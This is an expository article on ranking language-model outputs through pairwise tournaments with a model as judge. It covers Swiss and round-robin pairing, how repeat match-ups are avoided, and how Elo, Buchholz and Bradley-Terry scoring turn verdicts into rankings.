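# Ranking Model Outputs by Pairwise Tournaments with a Model as Judge

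## What a tournament of model outputs is and why it is used

A pairwise tournament ranks a set of model outputs by quality without grading them individually. A language model compares two outputs at a time and picks the better one. Each winner gets a point, and sorting the outputs by their points gives the ranking. The outputs can be answers to a question, research proposals, computer programs, or the full record of what an AI agent did on a task. People use this method mostly when there is no answer key and paying experts to read everything would cost too much.

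*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), which describes one team's entry in a machine-translation contest, traces the counting rule to the writings of Ramon Llull around 1280. Llull proposed that voters compare every pair of candidates in an election and elect whoever wins the most comparisons. The rule is now called Copeland's method. The translation team used it with a language model in place of the voters.

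### The procedure

Each output in the tournament is a candidate. The model that compares candidates is the judge (some authors write "critic"). Each comparison is a match. A round is a set of matches in which each candidate appears at most once, so eight candidates can play up to four matches in a round.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a compact version to find the best research ideas a model had written. The model produced 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 remained once the researchers had thrown out near-duplicates. Their tournament ran like this:

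1. Draw pairs. Match each candidate with another whose running score is similar. In the opening round every score is zero, so any pairing will do.
2. Ask the judge which of the two is better.
3. Add a point to the winner's score.
4. Repeat with new pairs for a fixed number of rounds. Si and colleagues settled on five.
5. Sort the candidates by score.

A candidate gets one point for a win and nothing for a loss, so its score is its win count. After N rounds, the score is between 0 and N.

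Swiss pairing, which is also used in chess, matches candidates with similar scores to reduce the number of matches needed. It is unnecessary with only a few candidates, which can play a round-robin, where every candidate meets every other once. A round-robin with n candidates takes n(n-1)/2 matches, which is 6 for four candidates, 120 for sixteen, and 19,900 for two hundred. Five Swiss rounds with two hundred candidates take 500 matches.

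Suppose a model has written four summaries of the same document, A, B, C and D, and the judge compares each pair once in a round-robin. C beats A, B and D, A beats B and D, and D beats B.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win count | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | win | win | – | win | 3 | 1 |
| A | – | win | loss | win | 2 | 2 |
| D | loss | win | loss | – | 1 | 3 |
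| B | loss | – | loss | loss | 0 | 4 |

The final order is C, A, D, B. The table shows only that C is the best of these four outputs, all of which may be poor. The order is also fairly fragile. If the judge had preferred B in the last match, C and A would have tied with two wins each, and D and B would have tied with one each.

In practice, many systems let the judge declare a tie. Many also ask it about each pair twice, swapping the order of the candidates, because judges tend to favour one position in the prompt.

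### Ranking outputs and ranking models

People use the same procedure for two purposes, which require very different things of the judge. One is to rank several outputs for a single prompt, usually to keep the best. The other is to rank models by comparing each pair's outputs on many prompts and pooling the results.

Pooling verdicts over many prompts can identify the better of two models even when the judge is often wrong. If a judge picks the better model on only 60 percent of prompts and its errors are independent, that model still wins the majority of 100 prompts about 97 percent of the time. Pooling doesn't help someone who wants the best answer to one particular prompt, because any two answers are usually compared only once, and a wrong verdict moves the worse answer up.

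In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google re-judged 4,000 matches from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. All five agreed only weakly with the users on single matches. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement arises because one person's vote is a noisy standard. Yet two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the nine competing models in nearly the same order as the human votes did. Their rank correlation with the human order was 0.89, where 1 means identical orders, although their kappas on single matches were only 0.27 and 0.30.

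The other three did worse, with 0.67 for two larger Anthropic models and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. So pooling removes noise but not consistent bias. By the same arithmetic as above, a judge that sides with the worse model on 60 percent of prompts will get the pair wrong about 97 percent of the time after 100 prompts, and more prompts make that error more likely.

Pooled figures can also mislead in the other direction, making a judge look fit for choosing among answers when it is not. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared the grades with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across the whole collection, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation was higher because most of the variation was between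 prompts (74 percent in the judge's grades and 81 percent in the reference scores). On some prompts all the answers were weak, and both the grades and the reference scores were low. That agreement doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to one prompt. Choosing the top-graded answer achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Landesberg shows that the same split applies when the judge gives pairwise verdicts instead of grades.

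### Why people compare instead of grading

An alternative to a tournament is pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one candidate at a time and the candidates are sorted by grade. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise from pairwise judging by whether the judge sees one candidate or two. Grading sixteen candidates takes sixteen calls, against at least 120 for a round-robin, but in practice the grades bunch together, which makes them less useful for ranking.

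*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote sixteen programs for a coding problem and then judged them. The task was to assign elements to groups by divisibility, and four of the programs were correct. When the model graded each program separately from 1 to 10, it gave twelve of them a 10. At least eight of those twelve were wrong, so a random pick among them would be correct at most one time in three. The program that grading selected passed the worked examples but ran too slowly on large inputs. When the same model compared programs in pairs, where the difference in method was easy to see, it chose a correct program that used a faster method.

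Stronger judges also bunch their grades, so the problem isn't limited to a small model judging its own code. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used only about twenty different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave two answers of similar quality the same grade about 67 percent of the time. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models as judges on 15,406 answers. On a 0–100 scale they mostly used multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Two or more answers tied for the top grade in 40 to 47 percent of prompts, which made the choice between them random. In a round-robin over the same answers, this happened in 4 to 10 percent of prompts.

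Even when grades don't tie, they may differ only by chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *ArenaRL* while training agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a group of attempts at a task, a judge scores them, and training pushes the model towards the attempts that scored well. As the model improves, its attempts become more alike and their grades fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers repeatedly graded the same attempts at one example query, the grades for a single attempt varied about as much as the grades between different attempts.

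Training then makes the problem worse. GRPO, a common training algorithm, converts each grade R to (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the grades in the group. Grades of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do grades of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The gap of 0.01 in the first group, which may be pure noise, therefore affects the model as much as the gap of 0.3 in the second.

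Zhang and colleagues replace the grades with places in a tournament. Places are evenly spaced by construction, so, like the grades, they don't show how much better one output is than the next. The tournament helps only if the verdict on a pair is more reliable than the difference between two separate grades.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is clearer instead of asking what their prescription should be. A judge that grades candidates one at a time needs to apply the same standard to each, but has nothing to keep that standard fixed. Comparing two candidates removes the need for a fixed standard and draws attention to where they differ.

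The most direct evidence comes from Landesberg, who had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers by grading and by direct comparison. Grading produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, compared with 3.9 percent for direct comparison. In 3,662 pairs, the grades were tied even though the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in nearly all of them, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. It could therefore often tell which answer was better even when it had given both the same grade.

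Comparing outputs also beats grading them when both methods use the same number of model calls, at least on code. In Singh and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 33 percent accuracy by grading and 45 percent by comparing, with 64 calls in total for each method, including those used to write the programs. *ArenaRL* reports a larger gap in its training results, with a win rate of 41.8 percent on travel planning against 16.4 percent for GRPO with grades, but this result is harder to interpret. The tournament judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the grading judge received only the final answer, so some of the gap may come from the extra information.

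Comparison is not always the safer choice. Landesberg's gain did not hold in every stricter test with four candidates. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two older judges named winners even when their own grades showed almost no difference, and often changed the winner when the comparison was repeated.

### Main uses

The most direct use is choosing among sampled answers. Guan and Du have a model answer a question eight times and run a knockout to decide which answer to return. Tournaments also suit research ideas, since nobody can look up whether an untested idea is good. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which ranks its hypotheses by tournament. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) reports a system that tests only the top four hypotheses of each round against patient data.

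Tournaments can be used to label data. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) give each training document seven matches and turn the results into quality labels. They adopted this method for carefully selected collections on which pointwise scores had bunched together. Tournament places can also serve as rewards in training, as in *ArenaRL*. Leaderboards use matches to rank whole models. For GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has a panel of judges compare the models' finished work in pairs and converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

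### Where error enters

The final ranking can be wrong because of the judge's verdicts, the schedule or the scoring, and fixing one of these does little to fix the others.

The judge decides each match, and it may favour the summary that comes first in the prompt, the longer one, or the one from a model in its own family. These biases recur from match to match, so extra rounds don't average them out.

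The schedule determines which outputs the judge compares. If the example of the four summaries stops after two rounds, A and D have each beaten B and lost to C, but they have not been compared with each other. No way of counting those four verdicts can rank one above the other, so another match is needed.

Scoring turns the judge's verdicts into a ranking, and it can lose some of the information in them. A plain win count gives one point for any win, whether against the strongest candidate or the weakest. This does little harm in a full round-robin, because every candidate faces all the others. But after five Swiss rounds among two hundred candidates, two candidates with three wins each may have faced opponents of quite different strength.

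## How pairs are drawn and repeat match-ups avoided

A Swiss tournament draws each round after the results of the previous one are known. This takes many fewer matches than a round-robin, where every match is fixed in advance, but it can pair the same two candidates twice. Swiss systems differ mainly in how they handle repeat pairings and what they do with a candidate that has no new opponents left.

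### The circle method

With an even number of candidates n, a round-robin fits into n − 1 rounds of n/2 matches, and nobody ever sits out. The usual way to write one down is the circle method. Seat the candidates in two facing rows and match each with the one opposite. For the next round keep one candidate in its seat, move all the others one seat clockwise, and match the facing seats again. For eight candidates, with A staying put, this gives:

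| Round | Matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–H, B–G, C–F, D–E |
| 2 | A–G, H–F, B–E, C–D |
| 3 | A–F, G–E, H–D, B–C |
| 4 | A–E, F–D, G–C, H–B |
| 5 | A–D, E–C, F–B, G–H |
| 6 | A–C, D–B, E–H, F–G |
| 7 | A–B, C–H, D–G, E–F |

Numbering the seven moving candidates from 0 to 6 makes it easier to see why no pair comes up twice. Candidates i and j meet in the round given by the remainder when i + j is divided by 7. For example, candidates 2 and 6 add up to 8, so they meet only in round 1 (counting from round 0). Because 7 is odd, this rule would match exactly one candidate with itself in each round, and that candidate plays A instead. The same argument works for any even n, with n − 1 in place of 7.

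If n is odd, the schedule includes an empty seat, and the candidate paired with it gets a bye. Over the full n rounds, every candidate gets exactly one bye, so the free points don't affect the ranking.

Rounds matter less with a judge model than in chess, where a player can play only one game at a time. A full round-robin could run all 28 matches in the table at once and give the same results. Rounds help when the budget is too small for all 28. Stopping after round 3 gives every candidate three matches against different opponents, whereas twelve pairs drawn at random could easily give one candidate five matches and another only one.

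### Swiss pairing step by step

A Swiss tournament also gives each candidate one match per round, but the running scores decide the opponent. The first round is random. Before each later round:

1. Sort the candidates by score and shuffle those with equal scores.
2. Go down the list and match each candidate with its nearest neighbour that it has not already met.
3. If the number of candidates is odd, give the one left over a bye.

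Without the shuffle in step 1, candidates with equal scores would keep their original relative order for the whole tournament, which could bias the pairings. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) include the shuffle for this reason in *SABER-MATH*. Their tournament ranks 150 solved mathematics problems by relevance to a query problem, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

Suppose eight candidates are labeled A to H in their true order, from best to worst, and the judge always picks the better candidate in each match. The table below lists the winner of each match first.

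| Round | Matches | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–C, D–H, E–G | A, B, D, E: 1; C, F, G, H: 0 |
| 2 | A–B, D–E, C–G, F–H | A, D: 2; B, C, E, F: 1; G, H: 0 |
| 3 | A–D, B–F, C–E, G–H | A: 3; B, C, D: 2; E, F, G: 1; H: 0 |

A random draw sets the pairs for round 1. In round 2, the four winners play each other, and so do the four losers. In round 3, A and D meet because both have two wins, and G and H meet because both have none. The other four candidates have one win each, and the shuffle puts them in the order B, C, F, E. B would play C, the next in order, but they met in round 1, so B plays F instead and C plays E.

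Twelve matches have identified the best and worst candidates and split the other six into two groups of three. A round-robin would have taken 28 matches. With eight candidates, no draws and every match between candidates with equal scores, three rounds always end with one candidate on three points, three on two, three on one and one on zero. Three Swiss rounds therefore can't order eight candidates completely, even with a perfect judge.

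When a score group has an odd number of members, one of them has to play a candidate from another group. With six candidates, for example, three win in round 1, so two of them can play each other in round 2 and the third has to play one of the losers.

The first round need not be random if something is already known about the candidates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ranked twenty AI debaters, each a language model with some extra optimisation, by how often they persuaded a judge. They used small preliminary round-robins to order the debaters by expected strength, then paired neighbours on that list from the first round. They think of the tournament as a sorting procedure that gradually corrects the initial list. That list put every version of GPT-4-Turbo above every version of Claude, which the tournament results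 did not support. The four rounds took 40 matches, compared with 190 for a full round-robin.

New outputs from a single model seldom come with such a list. Pointwise scores could supply one, but if the scores were bunched together, most of the order would still be left to chance.

Byes cause more trouble in a Swiss tournament than in a round-robin, because only some of the candidates get one. With seven candidates and three rounds, at most three receive a free point for sitting out. Chess organisers normally give the bye to a player near the bottom who hasn't already had one, because a free point there is unlikely to lift anyone into the leading places. Another solution is to rank by the share of matches won instead of the number, so that sitting out neither helps nor hurts. Singh and colleagues use a weighted version of that share in *V1*, their system for choosing among a model's own answers.

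### Why candidates with close scores meet

A match tells little if everyone could have predicted the winner. If p is the chance that the first candidate wins, the expected information in the verdict, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If one side wins with probability p, the result of a match gives on average 1 bit of information when p is 0.5, 0.72 bits when p is 0.8, and 0.29 bits when p is 0.95. Singh and colleagues justify their pairing rule in a similar way, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength. The information a match gives about that difference is proportional to p(1 − p), so one match between equals gives about as much information as five matches that the favourite would win 95 percent of the time.

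The candidates' strengths are unknown at the start, so Swiss pairing uses the running score as an estimate, which is crude in the early rounds. A strong candidate that loses to a stronger one in round 1 has the same score as a weak candidate that loses to a mediocre one, and the two may well meet in round 2. The pairings become more informative as the scores spread out.

Matching near-equals also leads the judge to make more mistakes. Two *SABER-MATH* researchers with experience of mathematical olympiads compared 200 pairs of problems by hand. The judge agreed with them on 78.0 percent of all pairs, but on 86.3 percent of pairs at least 50 places apart in the ranking from a full set of comparisons. On the pairs that both humans annotated, they agreed with each other 75.0 percent of the time overall and 85.7 percent of the time on the distant pairs. So a Swiss schedule uses most of its calls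 on pairs where a single verdict is least dependable. It is still sensible to compare those pairs, because a correct verdict on a distant pair usually confirms what the scores already show.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested the pairing rule by running a tournament of the same length with pairs drawn at random. Its final ranking agreed with the human verdicts 75.6 percent of the time, against 78.0 percent for Swiss pairing and 79.0 percent for a ranking based on all 11,175 possible pairs. This order matches the theory, but the gap between Swiss and random pairing is about five of the 200 pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of around six percentage points, so this is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

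### What a repeat match-up costs

Pairing by score tends to repeat match-ups, because candidates that are close in strength will often be close in score. In round 3 of the eight-candidate example, B and C nearly met again, but C played E instead and won. If B and C had played again, E would have played F. B would have beaten C a second time and E would have beaten F, leaving B, D and E with two wins each and C, F and G with one. C, the third-best candidate, would then have ranked below E, the fifth-best, even though the judge had made no mistakes.

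The repeat gave B a second win and C a second loss for the same fact, that B is better than C. It also took the place of the match that would have shown C to be better than E.

This assumes that the judge gives the same verdict both times, which is often nearly true. Khan and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word. At that setting, a judge shown the same text twice will nearly always return the same answer, so the repeat adds a point but no information.

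At higher temperatures, the judge can change its verdict when asked about the same pair again, so repeating the question might correct a random error. But repetition only removes independent errors, and errors on the same pair are rarely independent. *SABER-MATH* asked its judge about each pair five times and took the majority verdict, counting a three-to-two split as a tie. The judge agreed with human experts 77.5 percent of the time, no better than the 78.0 percent from asking once, which suggests that most of its disagreements with them persisted across repeats.

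Unlike an ordinary repeat, judging the same pair again with the candidates in the opposite order can expose position bias. Most systems that do this treat both orders as parts of one match, so the pair doesn't have to be drawn again in a later round.

Without a ban, the frequency of repeats depends mainly on the number of candidates. If two candidates with equal scores play and there are no draws, the winner moves one point ahead. They can't be tied again until the loser catches up, so the earliest possible repeat is in round 3. If every match is a coin toss and pairs form at random within each score group, eight candidates will average one repeat in round 3 for every three tournaments. Under the same assumptions, two hundred candidates over five rounds, roughly the size of the tournament Si and colleagues ran on research ideas, will produce about two repeats in 500 matches. A ban hardly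 affects the ranking at that size, but it becomes important in small pools and in long tournaments.

### A strict ban can leave candidates without a match

Georgiev and colleagues' tournament is a long one, with 20 rounds, and they ban repeats entirely. After a random first round, they draw each later round as follows:

1. Shuffle candidates with equal win counts, then sort all 150 from the lowest count to the highest.
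2. Take the lowest-scoring candidate that still has no match in this round.
3. From the others still without a match, strike out every candidate it has met in an earlier round.
4. If any remain, match it with the one whose win count is closest, choosing at random between equals. If none remain, it sits out the round.
5. Go back to step 2 until fewer than two candidates are left.

Computer scientists call a procedure like this greedy because it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises an earlier one. It is simple and fast, but the researchers note that it may leave some candidates unpaired.

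Even with only six candidates, the procedure can leave two without a match. In round 1, A beats B, C beats D and E beats F. In round 2, A beats E, D beats B and F beats C. Now A has two wins, B has none, and the other four have one each. B is paired first in round 3. It has already met A and D, so it can play C, E or F, and C is picked at random. Suppose D is paired next. It can play E or F, which both have the same score as D. If D plays E, then A and F are left, and they can play because they haven't met. If D plays F, then A and E are left, and both sit out because they met in round 2. The procedure has no rule for choosing between E and F, so it can leave A, the leader, without a match.

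The leader has trouble finding an opponent because the procedure starts with the lowest-scoring candidates, so those still waiting at the end tend to have the highest scores. The number of past opponents also limits how early in a round this can happen. By round 20 a candidate has met at most 19 others, so it can fail to find an opponent only when no more than 19 other candidates are still waiting. These are mostly strong candidates that have spent many rounds playing each other.

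*SABER-MATH* uses the finished rankings to grade search systems on the first ten results they return, so the missing matches are in the part of the ranking that affects the benchmark most. They probably do little damage, because a candidate that sits out once still plays up to 19 matches, and the final ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only the matches that took place. A plain win count would treat each round a candidate sits out as a loss, because the procedure awards no points for it.

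The gaps are avoidable in this case. Working from the top down would only move them to the bottom of the table, where they matter less.

### When a round without repeats must exist

The possible pairings form a graph, with a dot for each candidate and a line between every two that have not yet met. A full round without repeats is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching. One always exists during the first half of a tournament, regardless of who has played whom. After that, whether one exists can depend on the earlier pairings.

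Let n be even, and suppose n candidates have played r full rounds without repeats. In a graph with a dot for each candidate and a line between each pair that has not yet met, n − 1 − r lines leave each dot. By Dirac's theorem, if n is at least three and at least n/2 lines leave every dot, a closed loop passes through each dot exactly once. Because n is even, taking every second line of that loop gives a perfect matching, which is another full round without repeats.

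The condition is

n − 1 − r ≥ n/2, which is the same as r ≤ n/2 − 1.

A full round without repeats therefore exists for each of the first n/2 rounds, regardless of the earlier pairings. In the six-candidate dead end above, two rounds had been played, so the theorem guarantees a third. Pairing B with C, D with E and A with F produces that round.

For 150 candidates the guarantee covers 75 rounds, and Georgiev and colleagues play 20. Before the last round, each candidate has met at most 19 others, so it has at least 130 possible new opponents, and the theorem requires only 75. Any unpaired candidate in their tournament therefore results from the greedy procedure, not from the ban on repeats.

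A maximum matching algorithm would avoid the problem. It finds the largest possible set of pairs, which in these rounds always includes everyone. Edmonds's blossom algorithm is the classic example. To keep close scores together, the algorithm can weight each possible match by its score gap and choose the complete round with the lowest total weight. Squaring the gaps first discourages rounds in which one very uneven match makes several even ones possible. With 150 candidates, the computation is trivial compared with the 75 judge calls in each round, and standard software libraries include the algorithm.

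After n/2 rounds the guarantee ends, and a full round may really not exist. Take six candidates again, with this history:

| Round | Matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–D, B–E, C–F |
| 2 | A–E, B–F, C–D |
| 3 | A–F, B–D, C–E |

A, B and C have each played D, E and F, so the only matches left are those within each group of three. Each group can supply only one match per round, with one candidate left over. The two leftover candidates have already met, so round 4 must include a repeat or leave two candidates out, whatever algorithm draws the pairs. The same problem can arise whenever n/2 is odd, because two groups of n/2 candidates can spend the first n/2 rounds playing only each other. With 150 candidates, it can arise only from round 76.

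Swiss pairing will rarely produce exactly this history, since it tends to bring candidates from both groups together as their scores converge. A tournament that runs past n/2 rounds has already played more than half the matches of a round-robin. For six candidates, four rounds take 12 matches and the whole round-robin takes 15. The circle method always avoids repeats because it schedules all n − 1 rounds together.

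### Softer rules against repeats

Some systems only discourage repeats. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out the main idea of a published paper from the references it cites. Four models each propose an idea, and a tournament picks the one to keep. The first round pairs candidates at random. Later rounds match candidates with similar scores and avoid repeats "when possible".

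The number of rounds is one less than the number of candidates, so four candidates play three rounds. Without repeats, that makes six matches, which cover all six possible pairs. The tournament is therefore a round-robin, although the researchers call it Swiss.

It is also always possible to avoid repeats with four candidates. If A plays B in round 1, then C plays D. If A plays C in round 2, then B plays D, which is also a new match, and round 3 consists of the two remaining matches, A against D and B against C. Every pair meets once over the three rounds, and scores affect only the order.

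The same formula would be riskier with a larger pool. Six candidates would play five rounds, two more than Dirac's theorem guarantees, and the unplayed pairs could form the two triangles. A round-robin scheduled with the circle method would take the same 15 matches without that risk.

Chen and colleagues also have a rule for an odd number of candidates, which never applies when there are four. The candidate left without an opponent gets one point. Each match has four votes worth half a point each, so this bye is worth the same as a draw and half as much as winning all four votes. That is less generous than the usual chess bye, and it seems a fairer guess at what an average candidate would have scored.

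Singh and colleagues' *V1* goes further and allows repeats by design, at least in its pseudocode. The first phase gives every answer at least two different opponents, without repeats. The second phase sorts the answers by score and, starting from the top, pairs each unmatched answer with one up to eight places below it. According to the main text, however, this phase minimises the score gap "among unseen pairs", which suggests that new opponents always take priority.

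The pseudocode instead ranks possible opponents by score gap, and uses whether the answer has already met them only to break exact ties, in favor of the new opponent. For example, if an answer has a score of 0.60, a past opponent has 0.59 and a new one has 0.57, the main text's rule pairs the answer with the new opponent, while the pseudocode pairs it with the past one again.

That preference for new opponents will seldom have any effect. An answer's score in *V1* is the share of its matches that it won, with each match weighted by how far apart the judge rated the two answers. These scores are rarely equal. The main exceptions are answers that have won every match, which all score 1, and answers that have lost every match, which all score 0. Two answers in the same one of these groups can't have met, because one would have won and the other lost, so there is no repeat to avoid.

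Repeat match-ups may do less harm here than in a tournament with a judge at temperature 0. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for code and 1.0 for mathematics, so a second comparison can come out differently. If it comes out the same, the winner's score rises or stays at 1 and the loser's falls or stays at 0. The two scores usually move apart, which makes a third match-up less likely, but they do so because the same evidence is counted twice.

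A strict ban on repeat match-ups would have been feasible. The largest budget in *V1* for sixteen answers is 48 comparisons, equivalent to six full rounds, and Dirac's theorem guarantees that eight rounds can be paired without repeats. For eight answers and 24 comparisons, the theorem guarantees only four of the six rounds, but a full round-robin would take only four more comparisons than that budget.

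### Comparison with chess rules

Chess tournaments have long had rules for most of these questions. In a standard Swiss event, two players do not meet twice. If the number of players is odd, the unpaired player normally receives a full point, and nobody receives a second bye of this kind. The *SABER-MATH* ban is close to chess practice in these respects, but the pseudocode of *V1* is not.

The chess pairing rules are far more detailed than those of any of the model tournaments. Much of the detail concerns colours, because White has an advantage. Each player has to get a similar number of games with White and with Black, without long runs of either. With a judge model, the equivalent of colour is the order of the candidates in the prompt. Asking about each pair in both orders puts each candidate first and second equally often, which removes the main complication that chess pairing programs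 have to handle.

Chess also has ratings from earlier events. The most widely used version of the system sorts each score group by rating and pairs the top half with the bottom half, so the strongest player in a group of eight meets the fifth-strongest. This keeps the favourites apart for a while. Most model tournaments have no ratings to sort by, so they match neighbours or draw at random within the group. A designer who does have prior scores can choose either approach, but the chess method gives up some of the information from close matches to keep the contest open longer. That benefits an audience, which a ranking of model outputs doesn't have.

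Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021), in *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*, call the official pairing criteria "voluminous and complex" and propose alternatives. However, the complexity has the advantage of leaving little to interpretation. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, expects rated Swiss events to use one of its published pairing systems. Organisers who want a different one must submit a detailed written description in advance, get it authorised and present it to the players before the start. Tournaments of model outputs have no similar requirements. Two teams that both report "Swiss pairing" may differ on repeats, byes and whether pairing starts at the top or bottom of the table. The text and pseudocode of a single paper can also differ, as they do in *V1*.

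## How wins and losses become scores and a final order

The usual ways to turn a tournament's verdicts into a final ranking are the win count, the win count with a Buchholz tie-break, Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry model. They can produce different rankings from the same verdicts. The Swiss tournament below has eight candidates, P to W, and four rounds, with no rematches or draws. The winner of each match is listed first.

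| Round | Matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | P–V, S–R, T–W, U–Q |
| 2 | P–S, T–U, R–W, Q–V |
| 3 | P–T, Q–S, R–U, V–W |
| 4 | Q–P, R–T, S–V, W–U |

The true order is unknown, and some of the verdicts may be wrong. These are the scores:

| Candidate | Win count | Buchholz score | Elo rating | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 8 | 1530.5 | 1.53 |
| Q | 3 | 7 | 1533.5 | 1.42 |
| R | 3 | 6 | 1532.0 | 0.66 |
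| S | 2 | 10 | 1500.0 | 0.72 |
| T | 2 | 8 | 1500.0 | −0.26 |
| U | 1 | 9 | 1466.5 | −1.39 |
| V | 1 | 9 | 1468.0 | −0.96 |
| W | 1 | 7 | 1469.5 | −1.73 |

Sorting by each score gives four different orders:

| Scoring system | Order |
|---|---|
| Win count | P = Q = R, S = T, U = V = W |
| Win count, then Buchholz | P, Q, R, S, T, U = V, W |
| Elo | Q, R, P, S = T, W, V, U |
| Bradley-Terry | P, Q, S, R, T, V, U, W |

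### Win count and Buchholz score

The win count of candidate i is

sᵢ = Σ Sᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over i's opponents and Sᵢⱼ is 1 if i beat j and 0 if it lost. Systems that allow draws usually set Sᵢⱼ to 0.5 for a draw. After four rounds there are only a few possible totals, so ties are common.

The Buchholz score adds up the final win counts of a candidate's opponents:

Bᵢ = Σ sⱼ.

P and R each won three matches. P's opponents V, S, T and Q won 1, 2, 2 and 3 matches, so its Buchholz score is 8. R's opponents S, W, U and T won six in total, so P ranks above R. The reasoning is that three wins are harder to get against better opponents.

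Buchholz scores only break ties. S had the hardest schedule, with a Buchholz score of 10, and beat R in round 1, but it ranks behind R because it has one win fewer. The tie-break is also crude because it counts opponents' wins without adjusting for the schedules those opponents faced. In a full round-robin, it can't break any ties. Each candidate faces all the others, so its Buchholz score is the total number of wins minus its own, and candidates with equal wins have equal Buchholz scores.

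### Elo ratings

Elo takes the opponent into account at each match. All candidates start with the same rating, here 1500. If Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the current ratings, the chance that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/400)),

and after the match i's rating becomes

Eᵢ + K(Sᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ).

K is the step size, often 32. The loser gives up as many points as the winner gains.

For example, before round 4, P was rated 1548 and Q was rated 1516. The formula gave Q a 45.4 percent chance of winning. Q won, so it gained 32 × (1 − 0.454) = 17.5 points and P lost the same number. That put Q at 1533.5, ahead of P at 1530.5.

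Swiss pairing matches candidates with equal scores, so every match in the first three rounds was between candidates with equal Elo ratings. Each win was therefore worth exactly 16 points, and a candidate's rating depended only on its number of wins. In round 4, only two matches, Q–P and W–U, paired candidates with different scores, and these two account for all the differences between the Elo order and the order by win count.

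Elo ratings also depend on the order in which matches are processed. Processing the same sixteen verdicts in reverse, from round 4 to round 1, gives P 1530.7, Q 1526.4, R 1526.3, S 1502.8, T 1500.1, U 1473.6, V 1472.2 and W 1468.0. P rises from third place to first, and W drops from sixth to last. Giving recent games more influence makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but a finished answer doesn't change during a tournament, so there is no reason for a win in round 4 to count differently from a win in round 1. The order of matches within a round makes no difference, since each candidate plays only once per round. If a tournament draws pairs at random without rounds, the order of individual matches can affect the ratings.

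K determines how far each verdict moves a rating. When K is very small, the ratings stay near 1500, the predicted chances stay near one half, and the result is close to a win count. When K is large, the latest matches have the most influence. Processing the sixteen verdicts in reverse order with K at 200, far above normal values, puts S ahead of R despite fewer wins, because S's win over R now comes last.

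Real data show the same problems. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, computed Elo ratings for eleven models from 2,858 human verdicts, and some models changed rank when K went from 3 to 5. A common remedy is to shuffle the matches many times and average the ratings, but in their study some ranks were still unstable after 1,000 shuffles.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the dependence on order by fitting all the verdicts at once. It gives each candidate a strength θ, and the chance that i beats j is

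pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. These strengths maximise the product of pᵢⱼ over all matches, where i is the winner of each match. Only differences in strength matter, so the strengths are usually shifted to average zero.

This is the same curve as Elo's on a different scale, with one unit of θ equal to 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model and then publish the strengths as "Elo" ratings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) does this too. It gives the conversion as 400 log₁₀ β, but if β is the strength from its fitting formula, the conversion needs e^β in place of β, because strengths can be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

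An Elo update is a single small step towards the Bradley-Terry fit, since Sᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ is the slope of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to θᵢ. In the example, each candidate gets only four steps, so P and W end up 61 points apart under Elo, compared with about 570 under Bradley-Terry.

At the maximum, the slopes add up to zero for each candidate, which means that

sᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ.

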